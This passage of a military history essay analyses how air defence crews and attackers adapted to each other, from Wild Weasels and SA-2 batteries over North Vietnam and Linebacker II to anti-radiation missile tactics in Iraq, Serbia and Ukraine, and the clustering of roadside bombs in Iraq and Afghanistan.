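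The scientists therefore looked for evidence of how a tactic worked, as well as for a change in total losses. They used shell damage on returning aircraft to measure the effect of the guns, and crews' reports of attacks to measure the effect of the fighters. They also checked whether the Germans had changed their methods. The evidence that Window worked is strong by these tests, because losses fell abruptly, the German controllers sounded confused, and the Germans stopped relying on the boxes.

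Whether splitting the stream in 1944 reduced losses is harder to judge. The Air Ministry says losses declined steadily after the change, apart from the March raids on Berlin and Nuremberg. But in April Bomber Command turned to targets in France and Belgium to prepare for the Allied invasion, and by July the share of its bombs that fell on Germany had dropped from 40 per cent to 8 per cent. Its crews were spending much less time within reach of the night fighters, whatever formation they flew in.

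## Radar hunters and missile crews over North Vietnam, 1965 to 1972

On 24 July 1965 a Soviet S-75 missile, which NATO called the SA-2, brought down an American F-4 flying at 23,000 feet west of Hanoi. It was the first US aircraft lost to the SA-2 in the war. Three days later 46 F-105s attacked two missile sites, flying at 50 to 100 feet because the SA-2 could not hit aircraft below about 3,000 feet. The missile batteries had already gone. Anti-aircraft guns shot down four F-105s, and two more collided on the way home. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a "flak trap", with dummy missiles on show and guns hidden nearby. Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official Air Force history, says only that one of the sites might have been a decoy.

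Even when they missed, the missiles led to American aircraft losses by forcing pilots down to where ordinary guns could reach them. Machine guns and light cannon caused 90 per cent of American losses over the North in 1965. To fly higher, the Air Force had to destroy the missile radars or make their crews afraid to use them.

### Following a signal to its source

By late November 1965 the Air Force had four modified F-100F fighters, called Wild Weasels, in Thailand. An electronic warfare officer sat behind the pilot. His receivers compared the strength of a radar's signal on either side of the nose, which showed the crew which way to turn but not how far away the radar was. Hewitt, an Air Force pilot who later studied the programme, explains that from 1,000 feet up, a radar 10 nautical miles away is about one degree below the horizon, and a radar 20 nautical miles away is about half a degree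 below it. That difference was too small to read on the display, so the crew followed the bearing until they saw the site or flew over it.

On 22 December Captain John Donovan picked up a distant missile radar, and his pilot, Captain Allen Lamb, flew towards it behind ridges, climbing over each one just long enough for Donovan to take a new bearing. Past the last ridge Lamb saw a radar van in what looked like a village, and three missiles under a thatched roof. He marked the place with rockets, and the F-105s following him bombed it. Two days earlier, guns had shot down another of the four Wild Weasels during a similar search.

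If the radars were silent, crews sometimes went "trolling", flying close to suspected sites to tempt the operators into transmitting. When a radar came on, they attacked it. If the battery launched a missile, the pilot dodged with a hard diving or climbing turn, which the SA-2 could not follow, and then looked for the dust cloud raised by the missile's booster to see where to drop his bombs.

From April 1966 the Wild Weasels also carried the Shrike, a US Navy anti-radiation missile. It could fly about 17 nautical miles, but Hewitt puts its useful range at 10 to 12. The SA-2 was much faster, so if the Shrike was fired from further away, a battery could launch, guide its missile to the target and switch off its radar before the Shrike arrived. The pilot also had to dive towards the radar and then pull up to lob the Shrike at it, a manoeuvre the radar crew could learn to recognise.

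The work was dangerous. In the summer of 1966 the Air Force sent 11 newer Wild Weasels, two-seat F-105Fs, to Thailand, and by mid-August only four could still fly. Hewitt counts 48 Wild Weasels lost between December 1965 and August 1973.

### Destroying a radar or keeping it quiet

Measured by hits, the Shrike was a poor weapon. Nalty gives the figures for 1966 and 1968, and Hewitt those for 1972.

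| Period | Shrikes fired | Confirmed hits | Probable or possible hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 1966, Air Force | 107 | 1 | 38 |
| April to June 1968, southern North Vietnam | 35 | 0 | not given |
| August to October 1968 | 45 | 3 | not given |
| April to October 1972, Air Force | 678 | 1 | 59 |
| April to October 1972, Navy and Marines | 1,257 | 19 | 22 |

Hits were hard to confirm. The first Shrike that the Air Force fired in combat disappeared into haze and the radar went silent, either because the missile had destroyed it or because the crew had switched it off. Wild Weasels also often bombed the radars they had fired at, which made the missile's own effect harder to judge. Even a hit might not last, because the warhead was small. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Belli, a Wild Weasel pilot, found that a radar was usually transmitting again from the same area within 24 hours, and guessed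 that its crew had changed the antenna.

A strike force needed a radar to be silent only for the few minutes that its aircraft were within range. By 1967 suppressing radars in this way had become the Wild Weasels' main job, and one wing's tactics manual called the destruction of sites "normally of secondary importance". Between April and October 1972, American aircraft fired 2,330 anti-radiation missiles, counting both the Shrike and the newer Standard ARM. They scored 26 confirmed hits, but radars shut down 696 times. Some of those radars would have gone silent anyway, because their crews had learned to transmit briefly. Others stopped while guiding a missile towards an aircraft, which a crew was unlikely to do without a strong reason.

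The Americans also fired 574 Shrike missiles at known sites that were not transmitting, to discourage the crews from turning on their radars. Hewitt doubts that anyone could measure the effect, since radars sometimes came on a minute or two after such a launch.

### How the missile crews replied

The North Vietnamese crews' simplest reply was to transmit less. Early in the war a tracking radar might stay on for 10 or 12 minutes. Crews cut this to three minutes or less by letting search radars and ground observers follow the aircraft first. The radar's pulse rate had also doubled 30 to 40 seconds before each launch, a change American receivers could detect. Crews removed this warning by keeping the radar warmed up with no power going to the antennas, then switching it on at the higher rate only when aircraft were within range.

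Missile crews learned to recognise a Shrike launch on their screens and switch off their radars, and to wait while the usual hunting group of four aircraft passed. Some Wild Weasels then flew close to the bombers to look like part of the raid. By 1968 a second group of hunters usually accompanied the strike force, so a crew that switched on after the first group had passed became a target for the second.

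The Standard ARM, a radar-homing missile that the Americans first used in March 1968, could store a radar's position for a few seconds after the radar shut down. The North Vietnamese responded by briefly switching on a second radar of the same type to draw the missile away. In 1972 the Americans paired Wild Weasel aircraft with F-4s carrying bombs because, in Nalty's words, "no electronic trickery could deflect the standard aerial bomb".

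Missile battalions also moved between sites. Each had at least three alternatives and abandoned any site that it thought the Americans had found. The Americans used drones to provoke radars and cut the time needed to send bombers from six to eight hours down to three, but a battalion could still leave in that time. The only response that worked reasonably well was to attack at once, as the Wild Weasels did. Moving also kept the defenders from firing, because a battery could not shoot while it was on the road.

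Missile crews also adapted to American jamming. From late 1966 fighter-bombers carried jamming pods, which Robin Olds borrowed for Operation Bolo. Four aircraft in a wide formation could use the pods to prevent a missile radar from measuring their distance, but the crews learned to steer missiles towards the source of the jamming, and they could combine bearings from radars at separate sites to find the distance. In November 1967 missiles shot down eight American aircraft in four days. Investigators found that crews had moved some radars to a slightly lower frequency that the pods did not cover, and that the fighter-bombers had been flying too close together. The Air Force adjusted the pods and spread out the formations.

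In 1968 the North Vietnamese added an optical sight, which nobody could jam. This made a new kind of ambush possible. One battery's radar transmitted to hold the pilots' attention while another battery tracked them by eye and fired from an unexpected direction. The missile still carried a radio beacon that let its controllers follow and correct its flight. The Americans jammed the beacon, and fighter-bomber crews considered this the only electronic countermeasure that worked against optical guidance.

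### Missiles fired per aircraft lost

The usual measure of the whole contest is the number of missiles the North Vietnamese fired for each aircraft they hit. Hewitt gives the figures for 1965 and November 1968, and Nalty gives the others.

| Period | Missiles | Aircraft lost | Missiles per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | about 150 | about 10 | 15 |
| April to October 1966 | 548 | 15 | 37 |
| April to October 1967, aircraft with pods | not given | not given | 83 |
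| By November 1968 | not given | not given | 48 |
| April to October 1972, aircraft with pods | 2,661 | 41 | 65 |
| December 1972, B-52s only | 882 | 15 | 59 |

The missiles clearly became less effective after 1965, but the loss figures cannot be used to separate the effects of the different American countermeasures. Shrike anti-radiation missiles arrived in the spring of 1966 and jamming pods in the autumn. The pods then allowed bombers to fly at 12,000 to 15,000 feet in new formations, away from most of the light guns. Barker (1994), in *The SA-2 and Wild Weasel*, treats the jamming aircraft, pods, anti-radiation missiles and Wild Weasels as parts of one response.

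The defenders also began firing more missiles. *"Dance with death" in Vietnam War* (2012) reports about 30 a month in the first 11 months and 270 a month from July 1966 to October 1967. Crews with plenty of missiles may take poorer shots, which raises the number of missiles fired per aircraft lost even if the attacker does nothing new. In 1972 Seventh Air Force compared 102 missiles per loss that spring and summer with 58 in late 1967 and credited the whole improvement to chaff. The Air Force Electronic Warfare Center warned that this kind of comparison could mislead.

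The ratio also leaves out what the Wild Weasels did best, which was to frighten missile crews out of transmitting with their radar. A crew that didn't transmit usually fired nothing, so neither number changed. The ratio also doesn't count the aircraft that guns shot down while their pilots were flying low to avoid missiles. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *First In, Last Out*, guns caused two-thirds of American aircraft losses in Southeast Asia.

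Even the number of missiles fired is doubtful. American airmen reported at least 5,366 by April 1968, and the two periods of 1972 in the table bring the total to about 8,900. Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War* gives only 5,800 launches for the whole war. The American counts are probably too high because several pilots often saw the same missile. The North Vietnamese claim of 1,046 aircraft shot down by SA-2s is much less believable, since the United States confirmed 205 losses to surface-to-air missiles.

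### B-52s over Hanoi, December 1972

In Operation Linebacker II, from 18 to 29 December 1972, President Nixon sent B-52 heavy bombers against targets around Hanoi and Haiphong every night except Christmas. This time the Americans had the fixed routine. The bombers came in groups of three along common routes at about 35,000 feet, and after bombing they turned steeply, through 113 to 160 degrees, to get out of missile range quickly. Strategic Air Command (SAC) planned the raids from Omaha and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Linebacker II*, ordered pilots not to take evasive action on the bomb run. An officer quoted by HistoryNet said the common routes and altitudes were for "ease of planning".

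Jamming hid a bomber's distance but revealed its direction, and the regular altitude let the missile crews estimate the distance. If a bomber is known to be at 35,000 feet and its jamming comes from 30 degrees above the horizon, it must be 70,000 feet away, or about 21 km. If it were 3,000 feet higher, the estimate would be wrong by 6,000 feet, too much for a missile that had to burst within about 200 feet of its target. The crews therefore checked the distance by transmitting with their radar for a couple of seconds. They waited for the turn to do this because a steeply banked B-52 pointed its strongest jamming away from them.

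They had already shot down a B-52 in this way on 22 November. SAC's planners knew the turn weakened the jamming but thought a quick exit was worth it, and 17 B-52s had used much the same tactics over Haiphong in April without loss.

| Night in December | Missiles fired | B-52s lost |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 164 | 3 |
| 19 | 182 | 0 |
| 20 | 221 | 6 |
| 21 | 40 | 2 |
| 22 | 43 | 0 |
| 23 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 | 16 | 0 |
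| 26 | 68 | 2 |
| 27 | 73 | 2 |
| 28 | 48 | 0 |
| 29 | 23 | 0 |

The Americans lost three bombers on the first night, all hit by missiles during the turn after bombing. They lost none on the second night, so the tactics seemed sound, but on the third they lost six of about 99. Brigadier General Glenn Sullivan, who commanded the B-52s in Thailand, later wrote that the "post-target turn was the murder point." He had asked for changes without success.

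For 21 December the planners had 24 of the 30 bombers fly straight on over the Gulf of Tonkin, and spread the groups between 33,500 and 38,000 feet. Missiles still brought down two bombers, or 6.7 per cent, a slightly higher rate than the night before. The tactics changed more after Christmas. *Patterns and Predictability* recounts that SAC handed most of the planning to Eighth Air Force on Guam, and that on 26 December 120 bombers attacked within 15 minutes. They used four approach routes and seven attack routes and varied their altitudes and spacing. Two, or 1.7 per cent, were lost. Each came from a group whose third bomber had turned back, leaving the other two with less jamming.

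Nalty concludes that tactics were more to blame for the early losses than the jamming equipment, and that attacking from several directions at once from the start might have saved bombers. The turn after bombing was probably a serious mistake, because the missile crews waited for it and their hits clustered there. But five of the nine bombers lost in the first three nights carried an older jammer, and SAC then kept aircraft with that jammer away from Hanoi and Haiphong. High winds also scattered the chaff. On 20 December the plan called for chaff to protect 27 groups of bombers, but only four were inside it when they bombed and turned.

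The North Vietnamese were also running short of missiles. They fired 567 in the first three nights and 315 in the other eight, a drop Nalty attributes to American mining of the harbours and bombing of railways and missile depots. His figures partly support this explanation. The defenders fired 63 missiles for each B-52 they destroyed in the first three nights and 53 afterwards, so the new plans did not make the average missile less dangerous, and losses fell because the crews fired fewer of them.

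A shortage of missiles cannot be the only reason the North Vietnamese crews fired less on 26 December. They had fired 1.3 missiles per bomber on 21 December, about the same as on the first night, and the raid of 24 December stayed outside Hanoi's defences. On 26 December they fired fewer than 0.6 per bomber. They may have been saving missiles, but the raid lasted only 15 minutes, which also gave each battery little time to shoot. The RAF's bomber stream had limited the German fighter boxes in much the same way.

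## How radar crews learned to survive anti-radiation missiles, 1991 to 2026

By 1972 North Vietnamese crews had shown that the simplest way to counter an anti-radiation missile was to stop transmitting. Missile designers then looked for ways to hit radars that had stopped transmitting, while crews in Iraq, Serbia and Ukraine had to decide how much effectiveness to give up to survive.

### Hitting a silent radar

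A simple anti-radiation missile cannot steer towards a radar that has stopped transmitting. A missile flying at 700 metres per second, for example, needs 60 seconds to reach a radar 42 km away. If the pilot fires the moment the radar comes on and the crew transmits for 20 seconds, the missile must fly the last 28 km without guidance. A real pilot also needs time to react, and a ten-second delay leaves the missile without a signal for 50 of its 60 seconds.

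An attacker's receiver can usually pick up a radar from about 50 per cent farther away than the radar can detect anything, according to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a study from the British defence institute RUSI.

The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), like the Standard ARM used over North Vietnam, keeps flying towards a radar's last known location after the radar switches off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dealing With Air Defenses* (1999). But if the remembered direction is half a degree out with 28 km to go, the missile will miss by about 240 metres, too far for a small warhead to damage the radar.

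Designers therefore added satellite navigation, which lets a missile fly to fixed coordinates whatever the radar does. But someone has to work out the coordinates first, and they are useless once the battery moves. A second seeker can correct for some of the error in the coordinates. India's Rudram-II, for example, has an infrared camera to help it find camouflaged radars, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*.

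A weapon can also wait for the radar to come back on. Britain's ALARM missile, now retired, could climb, hang from a parachute and drop on the radar when it resumed transmitting. Loitering drones can wait much longer, but they are slow and easier to shoot down.

Crews can counter anti-radiation missiles by moving after each transmission or by setting up a false transmitter, as Serbian crews did in 1999. They can also leave their own radar off and rely on other sources for warning. Cameras, heat sensors and microphones give off no signal, but they have a shorter range than radar, and cameras work badly at night and in cloud. Passive radars use reflections of signals from other transmitters, so their performance depends on what is broadcasting nearby. A silent battery therefore usually depends on a bigger radar farther back that does transmit.

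### Iraq and the no-fly zones

When the American-led coalition attacked Iraq in January 1991, it used surprise and deception to provoke as many Iraqi batteries as possible into switching on their radars during the first night. Lambeth reports that coalition sensors logged nearly 100 radar emissions in the first four hours, and that aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24. By the sixth day, Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95 per cent. The coalition then attacked the silent batteries with bombs and other guided missiles.

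Lambeth attributes the fall to intimidation, which is probably right for many crews, but the attacks may also have wrecked some radars and cut others off from their command posts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm*, Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, put losses to surface-to-air missiles at "something like ten planes", although Iraq had fired thousands of missiles.

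Iraq may also have been an easier opponent than its reputation suggested. Lambeth describes Baghdad as the most heavily defended city in the world after Moscow. However, *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, from From Balloons to Drones, argues that Iraq's 58 missile batteries, which could reach about 40 km at most, gave its strategic targets only thin cover. Both could be accurate if Iraq had concentrated its batteries around the capital.

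After the war, coalition aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq for years. Lambeth says the survival tactics Serbia used in 1999 were first developed and tested there. "First" is too strong, since North Vietnamese crews had cut their transmissions in much the same way in the 1960s, and he does not explain how the tactics reached Serbia from Iraq. His main complaint, that the US Air Force should not have been surprised by tactics it had watched for years, is fair. During those years, the Air Force had made its electronic warfare exercises and inspections less demanding and lost many of its specialists.

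### Serbia, 1999

Serbia sent nearly all its mobile batteries out of their garrisons before NATO's first strikes and kept most of their radars off. The commander of the US Marine jamming aircraft in Italy said Serbian operators would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down. Buried cables carried radar data from the north of the country to the south, so a crew could get warning of an attack with no radar switched on nearby. NATO's political leaders also never allowed its air forces to bomb the most troublesome early-warning radars, which were in Montenegro.

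NATO assigned more than 100 specialised aircraft to the problem. Lambeth counts 48 American F-16CJs and 30 Prowlers, and ADBR's *An analysis of NATO electronic warfare operations over the Balkans* adds 26 German and Italian Tornados. The F-16CJ's receiver covered only the half of the sky in front of the aircraft, so flights of four split into pairs on opposite sides of a target area to keep one pair always facing it.

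NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs in 78 days. By the last week of the campaign, NATO could confirm that it had destroyed only three of Serbia's 25 or so mobile SA-6 batteries. The ratio of about 250 missiles per confirmed kill is a poor measure of the missile's accuracy, because pilots also fired at other kinds of radar, and when NATO knew where a battery was, it preferred to bomb it. Well over half of the HARMs were pre-emptive shots, which pilots fired without waiting for a radar to come on.

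The Serbs reportedly fired more than 800 missiles and brought down two manned aircraft, the F-117 and an F-16. Most of the missiles from fixed launchers had no radar guidance. Lambeth thinks perhaps a third of all launches were guided. He thinks NATO's commanders first underestimated the share because ten pilots might report a missile as harmless while the pilot it was following had no time to report anything.

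The surviving batteries still considerably hampered NATO. It had to add escorts to its strike formations, and it kept its surveillance aircraft outside missile range, in poor positions. Flying more suppression sorties also left fewer for bombing, though this made little practical difference because NATO had so few approved targets. The best-known restriction, a minimum altitude of 15,000 feet for most of the campaign, is weaker evidence for the value of silent radars. Lambeth attributes it mainly to guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which did not depend on the large radars.

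It is also hard to say how much of the silence NATO caused. If each HARM flew for a minute, the 743 missiles spent about 12 hours in the air in total. Even if NATO's raids lasted only six hours a night, that is less than 3 per cent of the raiding time. The crews must have stayed silent for the rest of it either because they feared missiles NATO had not yet fired, or because their commanders had decided beforehand to keep the batteries intact.

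General Short, NATO's air commander, came to believe that the Serbs preferred survival to shooting down aircraft. Lambeth explains that the batteries could hold back because NATO seldom found the Serbian army in the field, so the army needed little protection. If NATO had been killing soldiers in large numbers, the army's leaders would have insisted that the batteries fight, and both sides would probably have lost more.

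### Russian missiles against Ukrainian batteries

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its aircraft attacked more than 100 air defence sites and related targets in three days. Bronk, Reynolds and Watling report in *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (2022) that Russian reconnaissance aircraft had been mapping the positions from across the border since early February. Most of the successful strikes hit fixed radars and old SA-3 sites. The only mobile systems seriously damaged were long-range S-300 batteries whose crews had too little warning or lacked the spare parts to move. Many of the other mobile systems changed position during the second and third days.

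The Ukrainian batteries recovered partly because they moved and partly because the Russians sharply cut back their jamming after two days. The jamming had badly disrupted the batteries north of Kyiv, but it had also disrupted the Russian army's own radios.

The batteries that returned to action no longer tried to cover territory continuously. The launcher vehicle of the medium-range Buk, or SA-11, carries its own radar. Ukrainian crews deployed these vehicles alone, without the battery's search radar and command vehicle, in places where Russian pilots did not expect them. Bronk and colleagues found that this was consistently the most effective use of Ukrainian missiles against Russian aircraft.

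The Russian reply in March resembled the Wild Weasels' trolling over North Vietnam. Fighters patrolled at 30,000 to 50,000 feet as bait. If a Ukrainian radar came on, they fired Kh-31P or Kh-58 anti-radiation missiles from long range and turned away. Su-25 attack aircraft then flew in low to destroy the silenced battery with unguided rockets. Ukrainian commanders said none of these rocket attacks worked and Ukrainian soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles hit many of the Su-25s.

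The anti-radiation missiles destroyed some batteries, but RUSI's *Getting Serious About SEAD* (2022) attributes most of Ukraine's first 17 confirmed losses of mobile missile systems to ground ambushes, artillery and other missile strikes. It says the Kh-31P generally forced crews to switch off their radars only while the missile was in the air.

Bronk and colleagues left out details that might have helped Russia and interviewed only Ukrainian officers, who had reason to play down their losses. But the behaviour of Russian pilots supports their account. In early March the pilots began flying at 500 feet or lower to avoid the radar-guided missiles, and Ukrainian troops shot down at least eight jets in a week with shoulder-fired weapons. By April the Russians had largely stopped flying beyond the front line.

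In the Donbas that spring, however, Russian drones and jammers worked with artillery to find Ukrainian batteries, hold them in place and hit them. The Buk crews moved back from the front and used their radars as little as possible. Bronk writes in *The Spectator* that this made them more likely to survive but less effective, and that Russia had a kind of local air superiority near the front line from mid-April to August. Russian aircraft could fly there at medium and high altitude, but most of Ukraine behind the front remained closed to them.

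### HARM against Russian radars

In August 2022 the United States confirmed it had supplied HARMs to Ukraine, whose technicians had fitted them to Soviet-built MiG-29s. The missiles worked well at first. ADBR cites a count of seven Russian radars lost since the start of the war and considers it almost certain that HARMs destroyed some of them. By September Ukrainian attack aircraft were flying more often over Kherson and Kharkiv.

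*Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* describes this success as brief. Russian crews quickly learned to switch off their radars, and where their defences were dense enough, they shot the HARMs down instead. The North Vietnamese could not shoot down anti-radiation missiles. Being able to do so lets crews keep a well-protected radar on.

Ukrainian pilots have nevertheless fired hundreds of HARMs. In RUSI's *Ukraine's pilots are flying high-risk 'wild weasel' missions*, Bronk explains that the missiles now make Russian crews switch off and move, which gives rockets and cruise missiles a short time to reach nearby targets. Defence Blog's *Rare video shows HARM hit on Russian air defense system* says that pilots often launch a HARM towards an approximate area and let it find a signal.

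Ukraine has turned to weapons other than anti-radiation missiles to destroy radars. Ukrainian officers told RUSI in August 2025 that destroying one radar could take up to ten ATACMS, American ballistic missiles that fly to coordinates. At that time, Russia could replace its larger radars as fast as it lost them.

In 2026 Ukraine began to destroy more Russian air defence systems. RUSI's *Four Years On*, published that summer, reports that Russia had moved batteries deeper into its own territory to protect oil and gas plants from drones, leaving fewer near the front. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Set Record for Destroying Russian Air Defense Systems and Radar Stations* (2026) reports that in September Ukrainian forces destroyed more air defence systems, especially radars, than in any earlier month of a scheme that gives units points towards new equipment for confirmed strikes. The scheme gives units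 a motive to exaggerate, but each claim needs a video, which a separate government body checks.

The same month, a drone struck what was probably a Nebo-M radar 120 km behind the front, according to Stanovych's *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar* (2026). In November, drones hit three radars that protected the Baltic port of Ust-Luga, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026). Switching off a radar does not protect it from a drone that finds its target by camera. Long-range radars like the Nebo-M also let other crews keep theirs off. If Russia loses such radars faster than it can replace them, its missile crews will have to transmit more often or fight with less warning.

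### Is a silent radar a beaten one?

The four campaigns are hard to compare because nobody has published the same figures for each. No total is available for the sorties diverted to suppression in any of them, so the table shows the number of specialised aircraft where known.

| Campaign | Anti-radiation missiles fired | Confirmed destroyed | Attacking aircraft lost | Specialised aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
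| Coalition against Iraq, 1991 | over 500 on the first day | not given | about 10 to missiles | not given |
| NATO against Serbia, 1999 | at least 743 | 3 of about 25 SA-6 batteries | 2 | over 100 |
| Russia against Ukraine, early 2022 | not given | 17 mobile systems, most by other weapons | 19 jets, mostly to ground fire and shoulder-fired missiles | not given |
| Ukraine against Russia, from August 2022 | hundreds | some early successes, no total | not given | not given |

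Army Recognition's *Ukraine's MiG-29 fires anti-radiation missiles to break Russian radar lock* argues that suppression is the whole purpose of these missiles, so they succeed whenever a radar switches off, even if they don't hit it. The low number of aircraft lost over Serbia, the drop in Iraqi emissions, and the gaps in air defences that HARMs open for other Ukrainian weapons all favour this view.

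The number of surviving batteries supports the opposite view, as does the effort NATO had to keep making against them. RUSI concluded in 2022 that an air force that cannot find and destroy modern mobile batteries will not win control of the air against even a moderately well-equipped state. Lambeth also stresses that NATO never fully neutralised the Serbian defences.

The effect of leaving batteries intact depends on what the attacker can do despite them. NATO had jammers, towed decoys and guided bombs, and could hit fixed targets from above 15,000 feet while the Serbian missiles remained a danger. Most Russian crews in 2022 had unguided bombs and flew alone or in pairs. They needed to fly at medium altitude to bomb accurately, but the surviving Buks could reach them there, so a similar failure to destroy mobile batteries hurt Russia far more than it had hurt NATO.

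The defender also has to be able to let some attacks through. RUSI explains that American strike forces are built to threaten something the enemy has to protect, so that its crews must switch on their radars. In March 2022, Ukrainian crews switched theirs on briefly, from unexpected places, and drove the Russian air force back behind its own lines. Serbian crews kept more of their batteries out of the fight. According to Air Power Australia, they were still firing missiles on the last day of the campaign, but Serbia still had to withdraw its forces from Kosovo.

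## Roadside bombs and predictable patrols in Iraq and Afghanistan

American-led Coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had to keep moving among the population, usually by road, and insurgents attacked them with home-made bombs, known as improvised explosive devices (IEDs). *Space–Time Modeling of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq* (Braithwaite and Johnson, 2011) cites an estimate that IEDs caused about 63 per cent of Coalition casualties in Iraq up to the end of 2007. In Afghanistan, they caused 8,680 of the 14,627 American casualties from 2009 to 2011, according to Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012).

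### Roads, gates and drills

A base stays in one place, so traffic to and from it has to use the few roads near its gates. The base also needs regular deliveries of fuel and food, and anyone living nearby can learn roughly when the convoys come. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, compare the situation to a rush-hour traffic jam, which commuters expect but still join because they have fixed working hours and few direct roads. The insurgents were also limited, because they could attack a convoy only when one was travelling.

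Some of the predictability came from drills. After an explosion, troops commonly searched the area for more bombs, and Braithwaite and Johnson think this was probably how they found most of the ones they cleared. US doctrine also assumed that insurgents would return to places where they had succeeded until forced to stop. Both were sensible, but they brought soldiers back to the same places.

Insurgents could see much of this by watching. Sonin and Wright (2024), in *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics*, used declassified American records that list suspected insurgents observing traffic at bases, changes of guard and patrols. In 2006 Coalition forces detected such surveillance in 70 of Afghanistan's 398 districts, and they presumably missed some. Insurgents also left fake bombs, which could show them how troops moved and reacted or draw troops away from somewhere else,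 though the records do not give the purpose.

### Where attacks clustered

Townsley, Johnson and Ratcliffe (2008), in *Space Time Dynamics of Insurgent Activity in Iraq*, tested whether one bombing made another nearby more likely, using a method that epidemiologists developed to detect contagion. They took 916 incidents from February to April 2004 and counted the pairs that were close in both distance and time. They then shuffled the dates among the incidents 999 times and counted again. Shuffling preserves the number of incidents at each place and on each day, but breaks any link between place and date. The real data contained more close pairs than the shuffled data, and the risk was highest within 1 km and two days of an attack.

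Braithwaite and Johnson found the same pattern in 3,775 explosions from the first half of 2005. The excess was largest within about 1.5 km and two weeks of an earlier explosion. Insurgents may have been repeating what had worked, or each bombing may have drawn a Coalition response that provoked the next. Coalition operations followed bombings more consistently than bombings followed operations, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But *Space-Time Granger Analysis of the War in Iraq*, which uses leaked military logs from 2004 to 2009, found strong signs of retaliation by both sides.

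*The Battle for Baghdad* (Braithwaite and Johnson, 2014) found that explosions were more strongly linked to major roads than to recent attacks. The study divided the city into 3,456 1 km squares and modelled which squares had an explosion in each of 26 weeks. Squares with a major road had six to seven times the odds of an explosion, other things being equal. One explosion in the same square the week before multiplied the odds by about 2.4. A model based only on roads, population and the airport base fitted the data better than one based only on earlier bombings, but a model combining all these factors fitted best.

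### What surveillance added

Sonin and Wright started from a mathematical game in which a government can protect only some of its possible targets, and insurgents then receive imperfect information about which ones are unprotected. The better this information is, the more the insurgents should concentrate their attacks on the targets that look weak.

To test this, Sonin and Wright needed changes in insurgent income that the fighting had not caused. They estimated how well weather and soil suited opium, which the Taliban taxed, and combined this with the previous year's national production, which affected prices. In districts where insurgents had conducted surveillance in 2006, better opium conditions made attacks cluster more at certain times of day and in certain places. There was no clear change in other districts.

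This is good evidence that money and information worked together, but weaker evidence that surveillance caused the clustering, because insurgents may have watched bases mainly in districts where they were already well organised. Both results are also less certain when the analysis compares each district only with itself over time.

### Intervals between fatal days

Johnson and colleagues looked for a pattern in the days on which insurgents killed Coalition troops, province by province. They used the independent website iCasualties and fitted the formula

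τ<sub>n</sub> = τ<sub>1</sub> n<sup>−b</sup>

Here τ<sub>1</sub> is the interval between the first two fatal days, τ<sub>n</sub> is the nth interval, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. Across Afghan provinces, b was larger where the first interval was longer, roughly as b = 0.91 log<sub>10</sub> τ<sub>1</sub> − 1.25. If the first interval is 100 days, b is 0.57, so the tenth interval should be about 27 days and the fiftieth about 11.

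They explain the curve as a race in which the insurgents adapt faster than the army and sometimes pull ahead. If the insurgents' lead changes like a series of coin tosses, b should be 0.5, and the observed values are scattered around that figure. But many other processes could also shrink the intervals, including more troops on the roads. Part of the relationship between b and τ<sub>1</sub> may also come from the fitting, because overestimating the first interval tends to make the curve look steeper.

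The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique of the version published in *Science*, argues that the data are too selective. For Afghanistan, they include 440 fatal bombings, about 2 per cent of the at least 21,000 bombs troops had recorded there. The share for Iraq was 1.4 per cent. The critique also faults the theory for leaving out civilians and for dismissing rival explanations without properly testing them.

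### Jammers, armour and changed attacks

The Pentagon's response began in 2003 with a 12-member army task force. By 2008 this had become the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), with a staff of 3,100 and more than $4 billion a year. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) reports that JIEDDO had issued over 37,000 radio jammers, and that these had to change whenever attackers changed their methods. A jammer could also protect one vehicle but leave the bomb in place for the next, without the crew knowing it was there.

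The United States allocated another $50 billion to blast-resistant vehicles for the two wars. Insurgents responded to better armour with more powerful attacks, and to better detection with bombs that were harder to find. These changes cost them little, but each new countermeasure could cost billions. JIEDDO therefore increased the share of its money that went to finding the people who organised the attacks, from 32 per cent in 2007 to 38 per cent in 2008.

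Official figures reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine show that roadside-bomb incidents in Iraq fell from about 2,800 a month in late 2006 to about 500 two years later. JIEDDO's *Annual Report FY 2008* (2008) says that incidents in September 2008 were 33 per cent of the level a year earlier, and casualties 16 per cent. Casualties per incident had therefore roughly halved.

In Afghanistan, by contrast, IED incidents rose. DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (2010) gives 2,677 in 2007, 8,994 in 2009 and nearly 10,500 in only part of 2010. The monthly figures in *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (2010) can be used to calculate casualties per explosion.

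| Month | Explosions | Killed | Wounded | Casualties per 100 explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 450 | 49 | 237 | 64 |
| August 2009 | 554 | 55 | 333 | 70 |
| April 2010 | 475 | 17 | 230 | 52 |
| May 2010 | 544 | 34 | 250 | 52 |

The article suggests that better vehicles and more medical evacuation flights explain the decline. Evacuation could reduce deaths among the wounded, but not the total number of casualties. Four months are also too few to establish a trend, especially when the comparison is between summer and spring.

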